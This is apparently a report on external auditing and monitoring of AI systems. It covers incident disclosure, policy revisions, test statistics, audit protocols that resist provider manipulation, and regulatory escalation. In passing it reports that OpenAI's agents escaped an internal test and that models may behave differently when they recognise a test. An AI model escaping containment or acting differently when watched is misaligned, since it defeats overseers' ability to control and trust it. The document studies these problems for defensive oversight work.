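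An outsider can rarely verify a pause. By 25 September OpenAI had announced that it would stop most training and tool use by its most capable models. But according to OpenAI's October disclosure, agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were working on internal coding jobs on 3 and 6 October. Outsiders can't tell whether this broke the pause, because they don't know which models OpenAI counted as its most capable or when the pause ended. A developer that wants credit for a pause could name the models and activities it covers and the condition for restarting.

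The published incident reports are stronger evidence, because outsiders can read and criticise them. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a post by a specialist in testing chips and self-driving cars, calls the two reports OpenAI published on 20 and 21 July "unusually candid". Thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, credits the company with pausing internal use of a misbehaving model and describing the case in detail, but adds, "We have become numb to all this." If he is right, the people who read the reports have become more tolerant of such incidents, as have the people who write them.

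Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, reports that on the day of the lawsuit OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. If the evaluators are allowed to publish their findings, an external auditor could learn more from them than from another promise by OpenAI.

### Telling a revision from a retreat

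Safety policies need updates to stay useful, so a looser rule doesn't prove that a developer has lowered its standards. Auditors may be able to use Anthropic's revisions to its safety policy to work out what to ask when a developer loosens a rule.

| Revision | Was the old limit close or already missed? | Reason given | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation interval doubled, October 2024 | Missed by three days | Hurried tests were worse | More thorough tests, less often |
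| More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Unknown, but the rules took effect that month | Theft by staff adds little risk | No new measure in the changelog |
| AI R&D-4 threshold removed, February 2026 | Close | Thresholds had proved ambiguous | A higher threshold and regular Risk Reports |
| Pause commitment dropped, February 2026 | No known breach | Pausing alone might make things worse | Narrower commitments and regular Risk Reports |

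Timing is the easiest thing to check. A company that relaxes a limit years before any model approaches it has less to gain than one that relaxes it the month it would apply. By this test, the removal of AI R&D-4 deserves the most suspicion of the four changes, though the change to the pause commitment got most of the attention.

An auditor should ask whether a developer's reason for changing a safety standard concerns the danger or the burden of avoiding it. Anthropic argues that the danger from insiders is small, which a security expert could dispute with evidence. On pausing, Anthropic says it can't commit to its own recommendations for the industry unless others follow them, and it doesn't claim that the risks have shrunk. This defence is reasoned, but even someone who finds it convincing, as Williams and Freund largely do, should record that the standard is lower.

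An auditor should then look at what the company offers in exchange and who can check it. Risk Reports give outsiders information that Anthropic had not promised in any earlier version of the policy. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Unless the Trust asks for an outside review, the policy requires one only if a report covers a highly capable model and redactions have removed important information from it.

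The auditor should compare each version with the first as well as with the previous one. If five successive revisions each weaken a requirement by 10%, each redline shows only a 10% change, but the requirement has lost 41% of its original strength. Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval between lubrications in much the same way.

### The penalty for openness

Almost everything in this comparison comes from the companies' own publications. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the three-day delay if the company hadn't reported it, and KPBS notes that California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. An auditor would find very little to criticise at a developer that kept no old versions of its policy and published no incidents.

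Ranking companies by the number of failures they admit would therefore be misleading, as ranking carmakers by crash totals was. OpenAI has published 19 incidents, but that doesn't show it had more than a competitor with no incident page. Before comparing developers, an auditor should list what each one publishes: dated policies, changelogs, incident reports with the date of discovery, and safety reports for specific releases. If a company publishes none of these, the auditor should record its number of failures as "unknown" instead of zero.

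## What stays hidden, and can the outside view be distorted?

Outside auditors can test only the systems that providers let them use, but developers also run models internally. In July 2026, outsiders learned from the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal test. They could learn about the server outage a week before the attack only from OpenAI.

If a provider gives a new version of a public product to a few users first, a tester with one account will probably see the old version. When 2% of accounts have the new version, a tester needs about 150 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one has it.

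A chatbot that draws on earlier conversations may also answer a long-standing user differently from a new test account. Auditors can give their test accounts a history, but ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether the user has mentioned an illness, combine into 1,024 kinds of user. A panel of 3,000 tests would cover each kind only about three times. Volunteers can share their records, as the Uber drivers did, but these records don't show how the system treats everyone else.

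### Rare failures

Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests and finds no failures. If the system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A system that people use a million times a day could therefore still fail up to 1,000 times a day, though it might also never fail. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the auditor would need three million tests without a failure. At the $2 to $3 per task that MarginLab gave for its coding tests, they would cost $6 million to $9 million.

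The rule also limits what a test panel can show about drift. Suppose a dangerous failure becomes ten times more common, rising from 1 in 100,000 uses to 1 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that means 90 more failures a day, but 3,000 tests run after the change would have a 74% chance of finding none.

The tests must also be independent and resemble real use. An auditor who asks 30 questions 100 times each has run 3,000 tests but learned little about any other question. If one question in 1,000 triggers the failure, there is a 97% chance that none of the 30 does. The auditor also has to recognise failures. If the grader notices only half of them, 3,000 apparently clean tests leave an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the failure rate.

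Auditors can do better by concentrating on situations they consider dangerous. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns drug doses for children. A random sample of 3,000 questions would include about three of these. If the auditor asks 3,000 different questions about children's doses and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for that topic is 1 in 1,000, or about one failure a day if the system handles a million questions a day. This works only if the auditor picks the right topic.

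### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need white-box access to a model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to the code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Some researchers argue that auditors can use queries to find failures but not to show that there are none, because a system accepts too many possible inputs to test. An auditor who has the weights can search for inputs that make the system fail by calculating how small changes to an input would affect the output. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. An auditor limited to queries can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, so a safe answer may depend entirely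 on the filter.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. To show that it doesn't, an auditor with black-box access can only collect examples in which the answers don't adapt. It would be much stronger evidence if the model's internal calculations contained no trace of the user's politics. But finding such a trace wouldn't prove that the chatbot adapts its answers, because a model can represent a user's politics internally without using them. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internal state are imperfect.

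Developers worry that wider access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest running the auditor's software on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave them, or having auditors work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. OpenAI has announced four independent evaluators, which is a step in this direction.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The same training data or code can lead to many different models, so neither shows exactly how the finished system behaves. Queries test the finished system, cost less, and still work after the developer changes the model's design. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times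 the weight of likes, which amplified emotional posts. An outsider might have noticed more angry posts but couldn't have known about the formula until a whistleblower made it public in 2021.

One proposal is to decide when an auditor needs more access by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. Regulators would first decide what to presume, who has to disprove it and how much error to accept. The auditor could then work out whether queries alone can settle the question. For instance, if a provider had to show that fewer than one answer in 100,000 was dangerous, queries alone would require about 300,000 tests with no dangerous answers. An auditor who can't run that many has a specific reason to ask for the provider's records.

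These two positions are compatible. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a system is safe, which is much harder to establish than whether it has changed. Text-only tests have already detected a model replacement, which the provider's changelog confirmed. With a signal like that, an auditor can ask for one product's records from one week, a smaller request than full access.

Black-box results can be relied on to match how a system behaves in practice only if the provider gives the auditor the same system as everyone else, so Cen and Alur go too far when they describe the match as guaranteed.

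### How the results can mislead

A provider can distort an audit by improving only what the auditor measures. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta runs a searchable library of the advertisements on its platforms. According to Reuters, the company tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators' searches would then have shown fewer scams, even if scams that used other words remained.

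A provider could also recognise a tester's account and give it better service, just as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. It could use its terms of service to keep testers away. A model may also behave differently when the situation looks like a test, so good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

Results can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of political polarisation that independent scientists carried out with Meta. The study later drew criticism because Facebook's algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. Whatever the reason, the results may not apply to the algorithm that people normally used.

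### Audits that resist manipulation

Researchers have tried to prove how much a company can hide from an auditor. Most of this work is about yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and measures the gap between two groups' approval rates.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that answers honestly during the audit and then changes its model. They call an audit manipulation-proof if the measured gap stays accurate to within a chosen margin whichever model the company switches to. The guarantee mainly requires that the auditor know what family of models the company uses and that the new model give the same answers as the old one to every audit question.

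A simple lending example shows why the family of possible rules matters. Suppose an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above a single income cutoff, which could be at any of 1,000 levels. The auditor can find the cutoff in about ten questions by halving the range each time. After that, the lender can't change its decision about anyone without contradicting an answer it has already given.

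Auditors have no such advantage with large models. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions gives a better guarantee than picking them at random. In experiments, they also found that more flexible models were harder to audit robustly. They hope the results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

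Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room remains after an audit of limited size. If the company can deploy any pattern of answers, the gap can grow by at least

(*N* − *B*) / *s*

where *N* is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, *B* is the number of people in the audit, and *s* is the size of the larger group. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. It could widen the gap by approving the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 500 approved women, so *N* is 1,000. Even if the auditor checks 400 of exactly these people, the lender can reverse the other 600 decisions and create a gap of 60 percentage points. Checking 900 reduces this to 10 points. In the experiments by Verma and colleagues, actual models allowed less manipulation than the formula, because they couldn't produce every possible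 pattern.

These results are discouraging for a regulator that certifies a model once. They matter less to an auditor who asks new questions every month, because the auditor would soon detect a lender that reversed 600 decisions. But monthly audits work only if the answers are honest each time.

#### When the provider lies during the audit

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study a provider that gives the auditor false answers while its users get real ones. They prove that if the provider knows everything the auditor will use to judge whether its answers are plausible, it can always give answers that look both fair and honest, which makes a public benchmark a poor defence.

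An auditor can help detect a provider that falsifies answers to appear fair by using a private set of questions with known right answers. Suppose an honest moderation system would get about 90% of an auditor's 1,000 posts right, and the auditor becomes suspicious below 85%. A provider that needs to falsify 100 correct answers to appear fair drops to 80% and raises suspicion, but one that needs to falsify only 30 drops to 87% and goes undetected. The method therefore limits how much unfairness a provider can hide, but only if the auditor can estimate well how accurate an honest system would be.

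The 2026 protocol by Godinot and colleagues hides the audit inside a larger set of questions. The provider and the auditor agree on this set. The provider answers every question and commits to its answers with a cryptographic code, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random selection of the answers using private information retrieval, a technique that keeps the provider from seeing which answers were chosen. Some of the questions are canaries, whose true answers the auditor already knows, for instance from using the public service. If the provider's answer to a canary is false, the auditor knows that the provider has cheated.

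In an ordinary audit with 400 questions, split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing just two answers. Godinot and colleagues calculated how much their protocol would improve detection on several datasets, assuming the provider wants to hide half the gap. The best result came from COMPAS, a dataset on predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with race as the protected trait. In an ordinary audit, the provider would have to change 39 of 1,389 answers, and 50 canaries would detect this 68% of the time. With the protocol, the provider would have to change 156 of 2,778 answers, and the canaries would detect this 90% of the time. On a set of Twitter posts in which the smaller group made up 8%, the chance of detection was below 3% even with the protocol.

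The 90% figure is probably too high because it is based on the provider removing the whole gap from the large set, when it needs to hide only half. A rough calculation suggests that changing about 95 answers would give the provider an 80% chance of passing, the target assumed in the paper. The canaries would then catch the provider about 75% of the time, not much more often than in the ordinary audit.

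The protocol also needs a regulator that can make the provider take part, and a provider could still treat the whole large set differently from its users' questions. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) addresses the second weakness by covering the queries a system answers in normal use. The auditor holds a cryptographic code for each query and answer, and the provider proves, without revealing the queries or answers, that the gap across all of them is below a limit. This method also needs the provider's cooperation, and none of these guarantees carries over easily to a chatbot's free text.

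### What testers can do without the provider's help

**Ordinary user accounts** make it harder for a provider to single out an auditor. An auditor can also send the same questions at the same time from an ordinary account and one the provider knows is used for testing. If the test account gets 192 of 200 right and the ordinary one 176, chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in 300 comparisons. The two accounts may just happen to have different versions of the system, so the auditor needs several accounts of each kind. Subscriptions cost money, and some providers' terms may forbid automated use. A provider could still link the accounts through payment details or network addresses.

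**Unannounced timing** prevents a provider from preparing for a particular day. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that regulators currently have to give platforms advance notice, so unannounced official audits may require a rule change. A single surprise test will probably miss a short fault. If a fault lasts three days, as one in Claude Code's harness did in January 2026, a test on one random day in a 30-day month has a 10% chance of catching it. Testing on six random days raises the chance to about 50%, at six times the cost.

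**Rotating hidden questions** makes it harder for a provider to improve only its test results. Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise repeated questions through prompt caching, which stores earlier prompts to save computing. An auditor can check for this by mixing in new questions of the same difficulty. If the score on the old questions rises from 80% to 92% while the score on the new ones stays at 80%, the provider has probably improved little beyond the test. Someone has to write the new questions and check their difficulty. Rotation also doesn't help if the provider improves its answers to all questions on the tested topic and neglects other topics.

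**Several independent testers** are harder to recognise than one. If a provider has a 50% chance of spotting each of five testers, it will spot all five only 3% of the time, as long as they don't share accounts, questions or a network. The extra tests cost more and produce more false alarms. If each tester has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%. Requiring two testers to agree lowers that chance to about 2%, but the testers may then miss a change that reaches only a few users.

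**Comparison with field records** is probably the strongest protection, because hospitals, schools and users keep records that the provider doesn't control. For example, Austin's school bus cameras recorded further violations after Waymo and the school district had run a joint test. If a chatbot's test results improve while a hospital's count of its dangerous answers stays the same, the auditor should ask whether the tests still resemble real use. The mismatch doesn't prove manipulation, because the hospital may have become better at noticing mistakes. Field records also take time and privacy agreements to obtain, and they leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

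## What should happen when an indicator moves?

A signal justifies an investigation, but someone has to open it, gather evidence and decide when there is enough to act. Regulators of medicines and cars have done this for decades and have much more practice than AI regulators. They publish who makes each decision and how long it should take.

### From a suspected side effect to a new warning

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, a database of suspected side effects. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes what regulators do after someone notices a pattern in the database. EMA's safety committee, the PRAC, makes most of the later decisions.

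| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | EMA or a national regulator | Side-effect reports, studies, journals | Screening at least every six months |
| Validation | EMA or a national regulator | Strength of the cases, seriousness, whether the leaflet already mentions the reaction | Depends on urgency |
| Confirmation | One committee member or one lead country | Whether the signal is new and strong enough for the whole committee | 30 days |
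| Prioritisation | The safety committee | Severity, number of patients, other treatments available | At a committee meeting |
| Assessment | The safety committee | The company's data, trials, research | Usually two months for the company to send data and two for the committee to assess it |
| Recommendation | The safety committee, with a second committee's endorsement for some medicines | The finished assessment | Endorsement about two weeks later |

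A validated signal that needs data from the company therefore takes about five months, plus any wait for the committee to meet. Urgent cases move faster. A company that discovers a major safety problem must tell regulators within three working days, and regulators can restrict a medicine before finishing the formal assessment.

When drug safety assessors validate a signal, they look for cases in which the reaction went away after the patient stopped taking the drug and came back when the patient took it again. An auditor of an AI system can look for the same pattern if the provider still offers the old version. If a fault disappears on the old version and returns on the new one, the update probably caused it.

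A quick first review by EMA's staff removed most of the false alarms in 2025 before the committee spent months on them. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals that year. The committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 validated by EMA and 27 by national regulators, so EMA's staff reviewed about 36 potential signals for each one they sent on to the committee. By the end of the year, 39 of the 60 had an outcome. The committee recommended new information for patients and doctors in 26 cases and found routine monitoring sufficient in 12, and one case led to a wider legal review.

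EMA also tried having companies search the EudraVigilance database for signals about some of their own medicines. Between February 2018 and December 2025, the companies reported 61 signals. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one, and the EU has since dropped the requirement to report them. The companies probably added so little because regulators were already screening the same database. AI developers differ because their logs contain evidence that no regulator has.

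### From a complaint to a recall

NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, has an Office of Defects Investigation whose staff read complaints about specific models every day. Manufacturers also send figures on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and customer complaints every quarter. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* explains that no set number of complaints triggers an investigation. To decide whether to investigate, the staff weigh how often a fault seems to occur and how much harm it could do.

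In the first formal stage, the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA sends the manufacturer a letter asking for information. According to older agency slides, the manufacturer has six weeks to reply. The manufacturer may then announce a recall. Otherwise the agency closes the case or moves it to an engineering analysis, a detailed technical study. The agency aims to finish the preliminary evaluation within eight months and the engineering analysis within 18. The agency must investigate before it can try to force a recall (Insurance Journal, 2023), and by law it must also give the manufacturer a chance to answer.

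Manufacturers usually act before the regulator opens a formal investigation. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports 75,267 consumer complaints in 2019, of which 32,482 needed closer review. The agency oversaw 966 recalls that year but opened only 88 formal investigations, because manufacturers often agreed to a recall after informal discussions. Manufacturers also have a deadline to act, which Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, a law firm's guide, gives as five business days after they knew, or should have known, about the defect. Waymo filed its school bus recall 54 days after NHTSA opened an investigation.

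The formal stages are slower. Government auditors examined 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had missed NHTSA's targets, according to Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations*. The targets were 120 days for a preliminary evaluation and a year for an engineering analysis. NHTSA has since extended them to 240 days and 18 months. The new targets may be more realistic, but an investigation can now run for 26 months without being late. If an AI developer extended its targets this way, an auditor would record that the developer had redefined a threshold after missing it.

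Both processes are too slow for many AI products. DeepSeek released a new version under the same product name about every two months, so a five-month assessment would end two or three versions after the one that caused concern. An AI regulator should first ask the provider to keep the suspect version and its logs. It should also open the case against the product, so that the provider can't end the case by releasing a new version.

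### What AI regulators can demand

The EU's AI Act contains many of the same steps. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to a national regulator within 15 days of learning about it. The deadline is shortened to 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

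A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't have to be reported as an incident until it contributes to one of these harms, so incident reports will be late indicators. The monitoring data could show drift earlier, but the provider collects it, so an external auditor would have to go through a regulator to see it.

The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

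General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules that the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can ask a provider for documents and information. If these aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through its API or to its source code. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents without undue delay.

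An external auditor can't use these powers but can give the Commission a reason to use them. A panel of independent scientists advises the Commission and can send it a formal alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A dated series of test results would be useful evidence for such an alert. The Commission could then ask the provider what it changed in a particular week, which is easier to answer than a general question about drift.

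US states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. Both laws focus on catastrophic risks, so neither would require a developer to report that its chatbot had started giving people the wrong deadline for a housing claim.

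### Which changes should create a duty?

Laws often require a provider to disclose or re-evaluate a system after a "material change" or a "substantial modification", but rarely define how large that is. The Commission has published a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly covers further training of a model. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | Example | What the provider must do |
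|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a big change in refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts move beyond a set distance | Update the documentation |
| Component change | New standing instructions, filters, tools or routing | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

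Their numerical thresholds are only examples, and they leave open how to set real ones. The difficulties differ from trigger to trigger.

**Capability.** Suppose the trigger is a shift of five percentage points, and a model that hasn't changed gets about 80% of questions right. If each test uses 100 new questions, chance alone will produce a gap of at least five points about four times in ten. With 2,000 questions it almost never will. If the regulator compares each version only with the previous one, three updates that each raise the score by four points will add up to a 12-point gain without reaching the trigger. The regulator should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full evaluation. Setting a threshold for a new dangerous ability is harder, because the provider will find the ability only if someone has written a test for it.

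**Behavioural drift.** The most sensitive black-box tests can detect tiny changes to a model. If every detectable change required new documentation, providers would have to document many changes that affect nobody. A higher threshold could still flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones, because the amount of text that changes is a poor measure of harm. For example, a friendlier greeting alters every answer without hurting anyone. But if a chatbot starts telling people they have three months to appeal when they have one, some of them will lose their right to appeal, even though only one word has changed. A regulator could reduce this problem by measuring drift separately on questions where a small mistake could cause serious harm.

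A trigger based on component changes needs no statistics, but only the provider can see most of the changes. Regulators would also have to decide whether to exempt small ones. Anthropic, for example, might well have classed its 25-word limit for Claude Code as minor, yet the limit lowered test results. It would be safer for providers to log every change and for regulators to ask for an explanation only when a signal appears. Outsiders could then check the log against their own tests. If they detect a lasting change on a date with no entry, the regulator can ask the provider about the missing entry.

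Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist numerical thresholds, which would raise their costs and expose them to more audits. They suggest changing the official prompts regularly, or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, to make it harder for providers to tune their answers to the test. They propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing to protect those outsiders. It could require testers to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. That notice should come after the test so that the provider doesn't have time to prepare.

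### A plan for a benefits-advice chatbot

Suppose a welfare agency offers a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim and how to appeal. It runs on a commercial model the provider can change at any time. Because the chatbot only gives advice, it may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which covers systems that authorities use to judge eligibility. An ombudsman's office therefore monitors it from outside, and the agency has agreed to share its appeal figures.

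Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor an AI system as one of the field's open questions. The intervals, thresholds, error rates and numbers of appeals below are illustrative.

| Check | What it detects | Signal | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily change test: new answers to 20 fixed questions, compared with stored ones | Provider changes that alter these answers | A significant difference (5% level) two days running | Two days |
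| Weekly test panel: 200 invented claimants with known right answers | More wrong advice, including advice that a new law has made out of date | A CUSUM chart reaches 5.5 | About two weeks, if errors double from 4% to 8% |
| Monthly appeal data: successful appeals that blame the chatbot's advice | Harm to real claimants, including from questions nobody thought to test | 20 or more in a month, when 12 is normal | About four months |
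| Quarterly document comparison: release notes, policies and the agency's rules for human review | Announced versions, looser rules, less checking by staff | A looser rule with no published reason | Up to three months after publication |

The delay for appeals assumes that three months pass between bad advice and a decided appeal. If such appeals doubled to 24 a month, the office would have about an 80% chance of getting a signal in any one month.

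Suppose the provider replaces the model on 1 March, and the new one makes twice as many mistakes. The daily test should give a signal by 3 March, the weekly panel around the middle of the month and the appeal data in July. If the model stayed the same but Parliament changed a benefit rule, the daily test would show no change, and the panel would detect the outdated advice only if someone had updated the answer key. If the agency told its staff to stop checking the chatbot's answers on appeals, the document comparison might be the only check to reveal this before the harm appeared in the appeal figures.

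#### After one signal

The daily test would give a false alarm about once every 14 months, the panel about once every 21 months and the appeal data about once every four years. The office should therefore expect one or two false alarms a year, so its response to a single signal has to be cheap. (The daily figure assumes that each day's result is independent. A poor set of stored answers would make false alarms more common.)

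Within two working days, a staff member repeats the test from a second account, saves all the answers and looks for an ordinary explanation, such as an outage, an outdated answer key or an announced release. The office also asks the agency whether anything changed that week, but makes no public accusation and asks for no restrictions. If the signal disappears and nobody finds a cause, the office records it as a probable false alarm and keeps the answers in case a later signal points to the same date.

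#### After two independent signals

If nothing has changed, false alarms from the daily test and the panel should fall within 30 days of each other only about once in 12 years. But both checks send questions to the same chatbot, so a harmless change, such as a new answer format that confuses the scoring software, could set off both. Before counting them as two signals, someone should read the answers that the panel marked wrong. Signals from both the panel and the appeal data would be stronger evidence, because the appeals come from real claimants. Because appeals are delayed, the office would have to compare July's appeals with the panel's March results.

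With two independent signals, the office has enough evidence to make demands on others. Within a week it should ask the provider what changed between two dates, and ask it to preserve the earlier version and the logs. It should also ask the chatbot several hundred new questions on the topic with the most errors. Meanwhile the agency can have an adviser check the chatbot's answers on that topic. If the provider refuses to answer, the office can publish its results and refer the matter to a regulator with the power to demand records.

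#### After direct evidence of harm

Suppose a claimant shows the office a saved conversation in which the chatbot gave the wrong appeal deadline, along with a letter rejecting the appeal as late. Without waiting for a statistical signal, the office should ask the agency that same day to switch off the chatbot's advice on deadlines or go back to an earlier version that gets them right. The agency should then search its logs for other people who received the same answer, contact them and accept their late appeals.

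One case proves harm but doesn't prove drift, because the chatbot may have given the wrong deadline since its launch. The office can test for drift after it has acted, by asking older versions the same question and checking the chatbot's stored answers. If it waited for the result first, more people would miss their deadline.

The office should write down in advance which official makes each of these decisions and by when, then publish how often it meets those deadlines. NHTSA had set itself a target for finishing investigations, and without it auditors could not have shown that 33 of them finished late.
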